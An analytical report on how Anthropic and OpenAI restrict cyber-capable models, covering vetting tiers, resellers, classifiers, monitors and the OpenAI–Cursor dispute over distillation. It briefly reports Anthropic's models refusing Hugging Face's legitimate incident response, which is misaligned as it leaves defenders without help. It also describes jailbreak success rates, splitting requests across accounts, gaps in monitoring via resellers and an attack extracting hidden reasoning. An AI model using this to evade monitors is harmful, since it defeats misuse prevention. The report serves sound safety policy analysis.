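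To get Red Team Access, a testing firm needs outside proof of its standing, such as an accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof can qualify if its business registration is at least a year old, two of its testers hold recognised certificates, and it can supply a recent report or client reference. Anthropic also requires background checks and phishing-resistant logins. Anyone who steals an approved account gets the same reduced safeguards as its owner, so the applicant's security matters as much as its intentions.

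Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Even a company that runs a power grid must show that it has authority to test such systems and needs to do things Red Team Access doesn't allow. However, Anthropic announced that existing members of Project Glasswing would move into this tier, so the organisations it had selected before these criteria existed would start with the widest permissions.

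### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public and offered Project Glasswing's members an upgrade to Claude Mythos 5. Axios reported that Fable 5 blocked some high-risk requests about hacking and biology and sent them to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The US government suspended both models soon afterwards, but they later returned.

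OpenAI had to train GPT-5.6-Cyber separately from GPT-5.6 Sol, but Anthropic's current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. On that evidence, a customer with no interest in the blocked subjects loses little by using Fable. For each million tokens, Anthropic charges Mythos 5.2 customers at least $8 for input and $40 for output, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview, so Anthropic is relying on vetting rather than price to limit who uses it.

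Selling one model this way makes the safeguards more important. Most would-be attackers had no access to Mythos Preview, but anyone who pays for Fable 5.2 is using a model that can do what Mythos 5.2 can. A customer who gets past the safeguards could therefore use the restricted abilities without any vetting.

OpenAI similarly reserved Astra's most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers. In *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune that the testers were people and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, including the US government and companies already in OpenAI's trusted access programme. OpenAI declined to name them. It intended to extend these functions to Daybreak Blue once it was confident that it had balanced helping defenders with preventing misuse, but set no date.

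For everyone else, much depends on how well Astra refuses. OpenAI tested it with prompts designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some prompts still succeed, OpenAI adds classifiers and monitoring, and makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk.

### One product on different dates

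Customers who had no interest in hacking functions also got Astra at different times. The first organisations, all in Daybreak, got it on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT users and API developers were due to follow within days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock as further routes, although the availability statement quoted by 9to5Mac mentioned AWS but not Azure. On 8 September AWS made Astra generally available on Bedrock, where customers could also set up OpenAI's ChatGPT Work and Codex to use the Bedrock version. The schedule did not include Cursor, which OpenAI had already excluded from future models.

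The staggered dates frustrated users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised broader access soon, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar way, first to recipients whom the US government had approved.

Five days gives defenders little time to repair software. A short delay is more useful to the laboratory, which can watch a small number of customers and correct its safeguards before millions more get access. Once the model is on general sale, though, careless customers can get it as well as careful ones.

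The access route can also affect how a model works after every customer has it. OpenAI runs a monitor that interrupts Astra when the model seems to be taking an unauthorised action. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the task continues. Through the API, the task stops. A company that builds a product on the API must therefore handle interruptions that a user of OpenAI's own apps could resolve by reviewing the action.

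### Restricted models on cloud platforms

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Mythos Preview on their cloud platforms, but only to selected customers. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), the model was available in only one region, Northern Virginia, and only to organisations on an allow-list, whom AWS's account teams contacted directly. AWS gave priority to companies critical to the internet and to maintainers of open-source software, where a flaw could affect hundreds of millions of people. Gerstenhaber (2026), a vice-president at Google Cloud, announced a private preview for "a select group" of customers. Microsoft's *Claude Mythos Preview (gated research preview)* (2026) gave priority to defensive security work. None of the three sources explains how much say the platform had in choosing recipients.

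In the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic makes that choice itself. A cloud customer applies through Anthropic's website and runs a command to prove it administers the cloud account. If Anthropic approves, the customer can turn on its tier for that account, and access to Mythos starts about five business days later. On Google's Agent Platform, the customer must also turn on data sharing with Anthropic, which gives Anthropic information it wouldn't ordinarily receive when Google runs the model.

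Bedrock, which also carries OpenAI's Daybreak tiers for eligible customers, is harder to fit into Anthropic's programme. AWS staff can review some of the traffic that Bedrock stores, but Anthropic says the platform does not yet support the human review of safety flags that the programme requires by default. For now, Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers it has already exempted from data retention, so the reduced safeguards are available on Bedrock only to the customers who leave the least data to review later. Anthropic plans to admit others once it can monitor data that customers keep in their own storage.

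Anthropic has extended its checks to users of other companies' products built on Claude. A user asks the reseller for an enrolment link, connects their account to Anthropic's website, and applies for Defense Access or Red Team Access. The reseller still supplies the model, but Anthropic checks the user directly. The method works only if the reseller can reliably separate an approved user's requests from everyone else's.

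### What recipients may offer their own customers

A security company that Anthropic has approved for the Cyber Verification Program needs separate approval for each service or product in which it uses that access for clients. Anthropic can remove the company from the program for serving clients without this approval.

Anthropic accepts applications for two kinds of offering. In a managed service, a security company's staff operate Claude and give the customer only finished work that they have reviewed. In a "constrained product", customers use software the company built for defence, but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic limits constrained products to Defense Access and requires data retention for them.

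Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts to a model with reduced safeguards. A coding assistant like Cursor therefore could not turn on reduced safeguards for all of its customers. Customers would have to go through Anthropic's verification individually, if the assistant offered the enrolment link.

Anthropic announced in August that partners would build Mythos 5 into their products. The announcement, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can keep trying to steer the model towards harm. If a product returns only a list of suggested repairs, its user cannot ask for an exploit.

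Claude Security, Anthropic's own product for scanning code, works on this principle. Since 21 August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to use Mythos 5, but only to scan code they own. They receive a description of each flaw, ratings of its severity and of the model's confidence, and a suggested repair, which a person must approve. This lets many more organisations benefit from the model than Anthropic would trust with it directly. But an accurate description of an unrepaired flaw would still help an attacker, so the protection depends partly on customers scanning only their own code.

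OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program* makes much the same distinctions. Partners can put OpenAI's models inside products with limited tasks and selected outputs, or have their own trained staff operate the models and deliver the results. Cisco and Cloudflare are among the security companies involved. OpenAI reviews each application and warns that expressing interest guarantees neither a place in the programme nor access to a model.

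Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* is stricter. Partners may do authorised threat simulation, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions by taking it apart) and malware analysis, but they may give access only to internal security teams and must track each employee's use.

A small hospital or water utility may have nobody who could operate a restricted model, so a security vendor may be its only practical way to benefit from one. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, an action plan OpenAI published in April 2026, proposed reaching such organisations through security vendors and other trusted intermediaries. A laboratory that wants to protect these organisations therefore has a reason to supply resellers early, even while it keeps the model from most direct customers.

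### Who should choose the defenders

OpenAI's action plan, which appeared in the same month as Project Glasswing, did not name Anthropic but criticised the idea of limiting powerful models to "a very small number of approved partners". It argued that criminals were already using weaker models and would not wait for defenders to catch up. OpenAI thought frontier hacking abilities would almost certainly spread around the world, so what mattered was how many trustworthy defenders could prepare first, including local governments and small infrastructure operators as well as large technology companies.

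Safeguards can stop defenders from using a model during an attack. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company tried to respond using Anthropic's models. Forlini reported that Anthropic's models refused, so Hugging Face turned to an open-source Chinese model instead. An approved account with fewer safeguards might have helped, but an organisation that never expected such an attack may not have applied for one.

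Anthropic argued for limiting access to a small group because a wider release would need stronger safeguards. In June it acknowledged that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough to make Mythos-level abilities generally available. A vetted group could start work without those safeguards. If Anthropic chose the maintainers of widely used software, their fixes would also protect people who had never used the model.

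By then, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic reported that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to confirming, disclosing and repairing them. If that was right, having more people search the same software with the model would mostly have added to the backlog of flaws waiting to be handled. The argument is weaker for a hospital or bank with private code, since the maintainers of public software won't be looking for flaws there.

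The two companies disagreed more about how quickly to widen access than about how widely to extend it in the end. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools eventually. OpenAI wanted stricter vetting for more powerful models. The value of restricting access depends largely on how soon attackers get comparable abilities, which Anthropic expected other developers to have within six to twelve months of June. If attackers are a year behind, a small group with early access has time to repair the most important software. If attackers already have similar tools, the restriction does little to stop them and puts the defenders left out at a disadvantage.

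OpenAI's practice was only partly consistent with its objection. In early April, The Decoder's *OpenAI is building a cybersecurity product for a select group of companies* relayed an Axios report that OpenAI was preparing a security product for a small group. Axios had first reported that the restriction would cover a whole new model, but corrected this. Daybreak came closer to what OpenAI had advocated, since individuals could apply even for Red access. With Astra, however, OpenAI again gave the most advanced functions to a small group it had chosen, and it would not name the members.

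OpenAI could defend this by its own principle that more powerful models need stronger vetting, since Astra was Critical and GPT-5.6-Cyber was only High. Anthropic could have defended Project Glasswing the same way, because Mythos Preview was then its most capable model for hacking.

Anthropic meanwhile widened access from about 50 organisations in April to about 200 in June, and in October it opened Defense Access to independent researchers and bug bounty hunters. Anthropic still decides who qualifies, a commercially valuable power that OpenAI also has. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but only to Anthropic.

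## Why a reseller changes the risk of misuse

When a laboratory vets defenders one at a time, it learns who they are and what they plan to do. When it sells through a reseller, it may never learn who most of the users are. The argument for being cautious about resellers has four premises:

1. The model can do severe harm if someone misuses it.
2. The model's trained refusals sometimes fail.
3. The remaining safeguards depend on knowing who the user is and seeing how that person uses the model over time.
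4. A reseller leaves the laboratory with less of that knowledge.

If all four are true, selling a model through a reseller is riskier than selling it directly, unless the reseller makes up for what the laboratory can't see. The laboratory may still be justified in selling through the reseller, because the extra risk may be small or the reseller may be able to remove it.

For Astra, the claim about severe harm is fairly well supported, because the model developed working attacks against a browser and an operating system. Misuse could also become cheaper. OpenAI reports in the system card that Irregular estimated each challenge Astra solved cost about a third as much as one solved by GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. But Astra has these abilities whichever company sells access to it, so an argument against resellers in particular has to be based on the safeguards.

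### Refusals

Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% (53.9% to 64.1%) when tested with a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its refusals. The intervals don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The test's design explains part of the result. Automated attackers wrote the prompts by trying to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. Half the prompts came from an attacker OpenAI kept out of Astra's training, which makes Astra's score more convincing than if it had trained against every attacker. Even so, hacking was Astra's weakest of the five categories, while it refused 94.7% to 98.3% of jailbreaks about biology and violence.

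An attacker can also keep trying. Suppose each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the share of test prompts that Astra failed to refuse. An attacker who tried eight times would then be more likely than not to succeed at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so OpenAI ran a separate test in which automated attackers adapted to Astra's answers over several turns. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any allowed attempt. It did better than earlier models, but OpenAI still treats refusals as one of several layers of protection.

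These refusals are part of the model, so they also apply to a reseller's customers. OpenAI's cheaper models refused less often: GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% of the same hacking prompts, and GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5%. A laboratory that gave a reseller GPT-6 Sol instead of Astra would supply a model that is less capable of hacking but easier to trick.

### Classifiers

OpenAI tested the refusals with its other safeguards switched off. In normal use, classifiers also monitor Astra. Some read its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. If these suggest a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text while a separate check decides whether to block it. OpenAI also scans every conversation in two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations about hacking or biology, and a slower model, trained to reason about OpenAI's safety rules, decides which answers to block.

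These checks make a jailbreak much harder to find. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a chip for running AI models, for one part of its automated search. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI added countermeasures. Four outside companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, even though they could see which safeguards had blocked their attempts. OpenAI still expects any model of this kind to have some widely reusable jailbreaks. Refusals and classifiers together are imperfect, but they probably fail far less often than one would expect from the refusal test alone.

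Where the laboratory runs the model, its filters cover resold traffic as well as its own. A classifier can recognise an open request for malware without the user's name. This is a good reply to the argument for caution, because customers don't escape the laboratory's checks just by holding their account with a reseller.

The reply is less certain for cloud platforms that run the model themselves. AWS does not say who built the classifiers that flag traffic to OpenAI's models on Bedrock, or whether those classifiers include the ones that read activations.

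### Safeguards that depend on the user

Classifiers are better at recognising what a request asks for than why someone is asking, and OpenAI acknowledges that the purpose of a cyber request is often unclear. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that wider access would require more confidence about who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. A user can make claims about all of these in a prompt, but they may be lying.

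OpenAI therefore varies some of Astra's safeguards by user. For people without trusted access, the classifiers block attempts to search for vulnerabilities on a large scale or to chain exploits. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (code that shows a flaw is real) with its ordinary safeguards, but 92% under Daybreak Blue, which is for vetted users.

The stricter setting for higher-risk accounts makes Astra refuse most dual-use requests, which could serve either attack or defence. OpenAI's monitoring systems also process more context for these accounts. If an account keeps trying to chain exploits, for instance, OpenAI may restrict its access, ask the user to apply for trusted access, or ban the account.

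These measures depend on each account belonging to one user or organisation. But a coding tool may send requests from thousands of unrelated customers through a single account. If OpenAI cannot tell these customers apart, it must either apply the stricter refusals to all of them or apply only the ordinary refusals to the suspicious user.

Some misuse is also hard to detect from a single conversation. OpenAI's threat model includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. Anthropic gives the example of a user sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. It also argues that state espionage and extortion campaigns become visible only when its classifiers can compare many requests.

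Only some of the remaining safeguards therefore depend on knowing the user. Classifiers can stop a blatant request from a stranger, but stopping ambiguous requests and long campaigns requires more information. A competent attacker would presumably avoid blatant requests, so a laboratory has most reason to worry about the other two.

OpenAI has also come to rely more on knowing who its users are. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI as shifting from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive functions. Under that approach, not knowing who the user is matters more than it did when every customer faced the same refusals.

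### Sorting the alarms

A laboratory may need help from the company that knows the users. Suppose, using invented figures, that a coding tool sends a laboratory 1,000,000 requests in a month, 100 of them malicious. The laboratory's classifier detects 90% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
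| Legitimate requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All requests | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, or about one in 112. Malicious requests are so rare that even a decent classifier, with a small error rate on harmless requests, produces far more false alarms than correct flags. Even if the laboratory cut the false alarm rate to 0.1%, it would still have about 11 false alarms for each malicious request it caught.

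The laboratory could block everything the classifier flags, but that would stop 9,999 legitimate requests along with the 90 malicious ones, and the attackers could reword theirs and try again. If staff instead spent five minutes reviewing each flag, they would need about 840 hours for one month's traffic from one customer.

Attackers are much easier to find when you know which user sent each request. Suppose five attackers sent 20 malicious requests each, and 9,999 legitimate users sent 100 requests each. On average, an attacker would get 18 flags and a legitimate user would get one. Anyone who could group the flags by user would quickly find the five attackers. A laboratory that saw only the coding tool's account would have 10,089 flags and no way to group them by user.

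Real false alarms would not be spread so evenly. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to try to break into their systems, might be flagged as often as an attacker, so counting flags wouldn't distinguish them. But the tool's maker might know that the tester works for a security company, or could ask to see the contract for the work. An attacker could also divide the requests among many accounts so that none stood out. To notice this, the laboratory would need information that connects the accounts, such as payment details, which the reseller is more likely to have.

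### How much a reseller hides

In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer requests than the ordinary GPT-5.4. It warned at the time, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), that it might know less about who was using the model on other companies' platforms, in what setting and why.

OpenAI warned that access to models nearing a dangerous cyber capability threshold might come with limits on "no-visibility uses", including zero data retention, particularly for customers who come through other companies' platforms. Resale and zero data retention are riskier together than either is alone. If OpenAI knows the user but stores nothing, it can still rely on its earlier check of that person. If it has the prompts but doesn't know the user, it can look for patterns. If it has neither, it can only judge each request as it arrives.

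A reseller that has promised its customers zero data retention may have to choose between keeping that promise and offering the more permissive model. A hospital or bank that needs zero retention for legal reasons could lose access to the model through no fault of its own.

OpenAI warned only that limits "may" apply, and it was writing about a model with reduced refusals. In September it allowed AWS to sell Astra, a more capable model with stronger safeguards, and Amazon told customers that they did not have to share data with OpenAI. OpenAI evidently considered the loss of visibility acceptable for at least one large reseller, even with a model it rated Critical.

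For a reseller with an ordinary OpenAI API account, the main safeguards change as follows.

| Safeguard | What it works from | Effect of the reseller |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The conversation | None |
| Classifiers | The conversation and the model's activations | They still work, but OpenAI cannot adjust them for a user it can't identify |
| Stricter refusals for higher-risk accounts | The account's behaviour | OpenAI may have to apply them to all the reseller's customers |
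| Monitoring across conversations | Conversations that OpenAI can link to one user | Much weaker, unless the reseller identifies each user |
| Pauses for unauthorised actions | The model's reasoning and actions | The task stops and the user cannot resume it, as a ChatGPT or Codex user sometimes can; OpenAI cannot pause some requests at all |

The last safeguard is a monitor for harm that the model starts by itself, such as transferring sensitive data without permission. The monitor runs alongside the model instead of approving each action in advance, so Astra may do some damage before the monitor stops it.

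How well this monitoring works for resold access depends partly on how the reseller built its product. OpenAI does not use it in its Chat Completions API, where Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time. In the newer Responses API, a reseller can send requests that carry no lasting record of the conversation. OpenAI still checks each request, but it cannot link them or automatically pause the conversation. A reseller might choose this design for ordinary engineering reasons and unintentionally weaken OpenAI's ability to interrupt a dangerous task.

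Some resellers could be in a better position than the laboratory to recognise misuse. OpenAI does not necessarily know much about a person who opens a ChatGPT account, whereas a reseller that sells to businesses may know its customer's legal name, staff and line of work. A reseller that offers a coding tool can also see the project the user is working on.

But this information is split between companies. The reseller knows the customer, while the lab understands its model and may have seen similar attacks elsewhere. Someone who uses ChatGPT, a coding tool and a cloud platform for different parts of an attack may look harmless to each company. Selling through more resellers makes this more likely, even if each is careful.

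### What a reseller can do about it

The simplest remedy is for the reseller to attach to each request a safety identifier, which is a code that stands for one end user. The OpenAI developer documentation recommends making the code from a scrambled email address or internal user number, so that OpenAI can recognise a returning user without learning who they are. OpenAI can then block one user without blocking the reseller's other customers.

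Without identifiers for individual customers, OpenAI penalises the whole organisation. If its requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If they continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. All the customers of a popular coding tool would then lose access to the model because of a few customers' requests.

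With identifiers, OpenAI could group the flags by user, which would solve the first part of the worked example. But it could not tell from the identifiers which of the heavily flagged users were penetration testers. It also could not reliably connect a person's activity across resellers, because each reseller may create its identifiers differently.

OpenAI recommends identifiers but does not require them. Its documentation describes blocking individual users for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, but does not mention hacking. The Astra system card presents identifiers as part of enforcement against hacking as well, so OpenAI may use them more widely than the documentation suggests. OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier, even one blocked by mistake. A person who was rightly blocked can return under a new account unless the reseller prevents it, which OpenAI asks resellers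 to do.

A reseller can also check customers before giving them riskier functions. It could ask for proof of identity, confirm that a company exists, or require evidence that a customer has permission to test a system. If it lacks the staff for this, it can send customers to the laboratory's own vetting, as Anthropic allows with its enrolment links. These checks recover much of what the laboratory would know about a direct customer, but only for customers who agree to them. The ordinary safeguards still have to cover everyone else.

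Cloud platforms that resell a model can take over some of the developer's monitoring. Bedrock customers at first had to share their Fable 5 traffic with Anthropic, as InfoQ reported, but AWS now carries out the required human review itself.

For OpenAI's models, AWS ordinarily stores only the traffic that classifiers flag, so a campaign made up of requests that each look harmless might leave little for AWS to examine later. Misuse of this kind led Anthropic to require a fuller record on every platform.

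Even AWS's fuller monitoring identifies only AWS's direct customer. If that customer has thousands of users, AWS can find a suspicious pattern without knowing whether one person or fifty produced it, so it must rely on the customer to investigate.

Companies that make coding tools can see more of the user's work. They can filter prompts and answers, as GitHub does for Copilot, and could also compare a flagged request with the surrounding project. This might show that a user asking for an exploit is testing a fix to their own company's software. But it would require examining customers' private code, and many customers chose zero data retention to avoid leaving such material for anyone to read.

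Some resellers can reduce the risk below that of direct access. A security product that returns only suggested repairs gives its users fewer opportunities to misuse the model than an open chat window does. A routing service that forwards any prompt from any customer offers no such protection. The four premises therefore apply much more strongly to some resellers than to others, and a rule that treated all resellers alike would restrict some safe products without addressing what makes others dangerous.

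Most of these remedies also depend on the reseller's honesty and effort. A laboratory can test a filter it runs itself, but it cannot easily tell whether a reseller has given a blocked customer a new identifier or looked closely at the evidence for a penetration test. The reseller loses revenue when it turns customers away, so it has a reason to be lenient. A contract can require identifiers, set vetting standards and allow inspections, but the laboratory must still detect a breach before it can enforce the terms. OpenAI used both contractual and technical measures when it agreed in December to keep supplying Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, and improvements to the company's own safeguards.

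## The dispute over OpenAI models in Cursor

OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years when SpaceX bought the company. SpaceX also owned xAI, the laboratory behind the Grok models, so a competitor now controlled one of OpenAI's resellers. Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor. Three months later, it agreed to continue supplying Cursor and added the model it had been withholding.

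### From the purchase to the new agreement

SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and reached a tentative agreement to merge with Cursor in late April. Fortune (2026) reported in June that SpaceX wanted a coding agent, a program that carries out programming tasks with little supervision, to compete with products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. By then, SpaceX's AI division and Cursor had spent months training a model together. The $60 billion purchase closed on 14 August, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026).

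On 28 August OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to end the contract and proposed to cut off Cursor on 12 November. Until then, Cursor could keep the OpenAI models it already had but would get no new ones. The first model it missed was Astra, which OpenAI began releasing to other customers six days after the notice.

Cursor, which had an interest in making the loss look small, replied that OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of its traffic. That share is a poor guide to how many customers would miss the models, since a programmer might use one only for the hardest problems.

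Anthropic decided to keep supplying Cursor, although its Claude Code also competes with Cursor. In late November, Cursor's command-line tool supported models from Anthropic and Google, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who had become a SpaceX executive, said the company was "continuing to double down" on offering a choice of models.

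On 12 November, OpenAI announced a temporary extension of access instead of cutting it off, and gave no end date. 송 (2026), in *오픈AI, 8월 통보한 그록 빌드 차단 철회…GPT-6 아스트라·솔 6.2 계속 쓴다*, relays Gizmodo's impression that OpenAI kept postponing the cutoff.

On 30 November, SpaceX renamed Cursor "Grok Build". SpaceX already had a terminal tool with that name, which kept its interface but now ran on Cursor's software.

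On 2 December, the two companies posted on X within minutes of each other to announce a new agreement. OpenAI also added the news to its August notice. It said its models would stay in Grok Build and that the agreement would "expand access to Astra models to more developers and businesses". Grok Build said it now had the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra and Sol 6.2.

SpaceX therefore ended up with more access to OpenAI's models than Cursor had in August. Its customers gained the models OpenAI had withheld, and the terminal tool may have gained OpenAI models too. Engadget did not mention OpenAI among the tool's suppliers in November, but by 3 December users could switch between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Grok models with a typed command, according to a Crypto Briefing report that 송 cites.

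### What the companies have not disclosed

Reuters reported that neither company disclosed the financial terms. Clubic, a French technology site, noted that OpenAI gave almost no detail about the new protections for its models and their outputs.

OpenAI's standard terms already forbid customers to use its outputs to develop competing models. The new protections could add penalties or a right to inspect SpaceX's records, or mostly restate that ban. The announcements also leave open how long the agreement lasts and whether SpaceX must give OpenAI a way to tell end users apart. Without knowing these details, outsiders cannot judge whether the contract would prevent the conduct OpenAI said it feared.

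OpenAI also credited "important technical progress" by the two companies' teams. It did not say what they had built, or whether the work concerned hacking, the copying of its models or something else.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI's August notice refers to a clause in its contract with Cursor, to the past conduct of two of Elon Musk's companies, and to Astra. Each serves a different purpose in OpenAI's argument.

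The clause let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners. This explains how OpenAI could leave and why it acted in August, but not why it wanted to leave. The proposed cutoff fell exactly 90 days after the purchase closed, which would fit a 90-day window, although OpenAI has not published the length. Because of the deadline, OpenAI could not wait long to see how SpaceX behaved as Cursor's owner and had to decide largely on the record of Musk's other companies.

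One of those was Twitter, now part of SpaceX. OpenAI alleges that Twitter broke a contract with it after Musk bought the company, and links to a *New York Times* article from April 2023. Musk had announced in December 2022 that he had paused OpenAI's access to Twitter's database. If OpenAI means the agreement behind that access, Twitter was supplying OpenAI. The episode would then be evidence that a Musk company might abandon a deal, but little evidence of whether SpaceX would misuse a model.

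The other company was xAI, and the complaint about it is much more relevant to this dispute. Benzinga (2026) reports that Musk testified in a federal court in Oakland that xAI had used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, on OpenAI's models to train Grok. OpenAI describes the testimony as an admission that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service, and adds that xAI's own terms are similar. The press accounts describe an admission that xAI used distillation. OpenAI interprets this as a breach, which is a natural reading given the ban on developing competing models.

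The distillation Musk described took place long before xAI joined SpaceX, according to Gizmodo, as relayed by 송. In its notice, OpenAI does not accuse Cursor of distilling anything, and it praises Cursor's team.

OpenAI's last reason was that, as its models grew more capable, it had "a new level of accountability" for making sure customers used Astra within its terms. The notice doesn't mention hacking, but it links the model's name to the 7 August announcement that Astra might be Critical.

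OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, four days after it gave notice, so the designation can't have triggered the decision. But the suspicion behind the designation was already three weeks old and had led OpenAI to restrict its own staff's work on the model. OpenAI could reasonably have weighed that suspicion in its decision about Cursor too. The wording of the notice suggests that it did, as an additional reason, since OpenAI sets out its distrust of SpaceX first and then says that it "also" has this new accountability.

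### Distillation as a ground for refusal

To distil a model, a developer collects many of its answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Laboratories do this to their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Gizmodo noted that the practice is common and not illegal, but that frontier laboratories often forbid it in their terms.

OpenAI uses the term "adversarial distillation" for doing this systematically and without permission. It has a commercial reason to object, since a competitor could get some of the benefit of its research by paying only for the answers. It also argues that the practice is a safety risk, because the new model may learn the old one's abilities without learning to refuse dangerous requests, and its owner may not add the classifiers and monitoring used with the original. Successfully copying Astra could put some of its hacking ability in a model that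 OpenAI does not control.

The most useful material for copying a model through distillation is its reasoning, the working it produces before an answer. OpenAI hides the full reasoning from customers. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that, in an internal OpenAI study, models trained on exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks than models trained on summaries of it. The advantage persisted after further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The result supports the link between distillation and cyber risk, but it comes from OpenAI, which benefits from claiming that link.

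Outsiders were already trying to extract the models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation that began by early July. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models to expose the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering its databases. OpenAI did not cite this campaign in its notice to SpaceX, and the campaign's timing is not evidence that SpaceX was involved.

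OpenAI announced new defences on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In GPT-6.2 Astra, a new version of the model, it tied each piece of hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it. It also stopped older models with weaker safeguards from reading that reasoning. These changes suggest that some attackers moved the reasoning into a different conversation, or passed it to an older model that was easier to trick, and asked the model to write it out.

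To measure the effect, OpenAI had six AI models attack Astra. The models adapted their methods but could not see Astra's internal workings. The figures are averages across the six models.

| What the attack tried to extract | Success against GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

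These are large improvements, and OpenAI has begun applying some of them to the original GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI ran the tests itself, and it compared different models as well as different safeguards. Attackers with months to work may also find methods that the six models did not.

송 presents these figures as the technical basis for the December agreement. The timing and terms are consistent with that, since OpenAI published the figures between the extension and the agreement, and the agreement included protections for OpenAI's outputs. But OpenAI has not made the connection itself. The new defences protect GPT-6.2 wherever OpenAI sells it, whereas OpenAI's statement about Grok Build referred to progress it had made with SpaceX.

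Hiding the reasoning also leaves a problem particular to resellers, which routinely handle their customers' questions and the model's finished answers. A dishonest owner of a coding tool could save both and use them for training without sending OpenAI any unusual requests. OpenAI looks for extraction campaigns by examining networks of accounts, and in 2026 it took action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable. That kind of search would not reveal what a reseller later did with answers its customers had legitimately requested. No published evidence shows that Cursor or SpaceX did this, but a supplier would struggle to detect such a breach, which makes the owner's honesty more important.

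OpenAI has limited help from the law. In April, a House of Representatives committee unanimously passed a bill on the theft of American models, but according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, the bill addresses extraction by "entities of concern" that threaten national security. A dispute between two American companies would fall mainly under their contract. A supplier that expects its customer to break a contract, and doubts that it would detect the breach, has a coherent reason to refuse to sign one.

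### Cyber risk, distrust or competition

OpenAI may have had reasons beyond those it stated. It might have acted because reselling a dangerous model was unsafe, because it distrusted SpaceX, or because it did not want to strengthen a competitor. Each motive would likely lead to somewhat different behaviour.

| | Cyber risk from resale | Distrust of SpaceX | Competition with SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
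| Other resellers | Refused or delayed unless their safeguards are better | Supplied if OpenAI trusts their owners | Supplied if they are not serious rivals |
| Models Cursor loses | Only the most dangerous | All of them, as soon as the contract allows | The best ones at least |
| Developers using their own OpenAI accounts in Cursor | Allowed, since OpenAI knows who they are | Discouraged where Cursor handles the answers | Allowed, since they pay OpenAI directly |
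| What must change before supply resumes | The danger or the safeguards | The assurances about SpaceX's conduct | The commercial balance |

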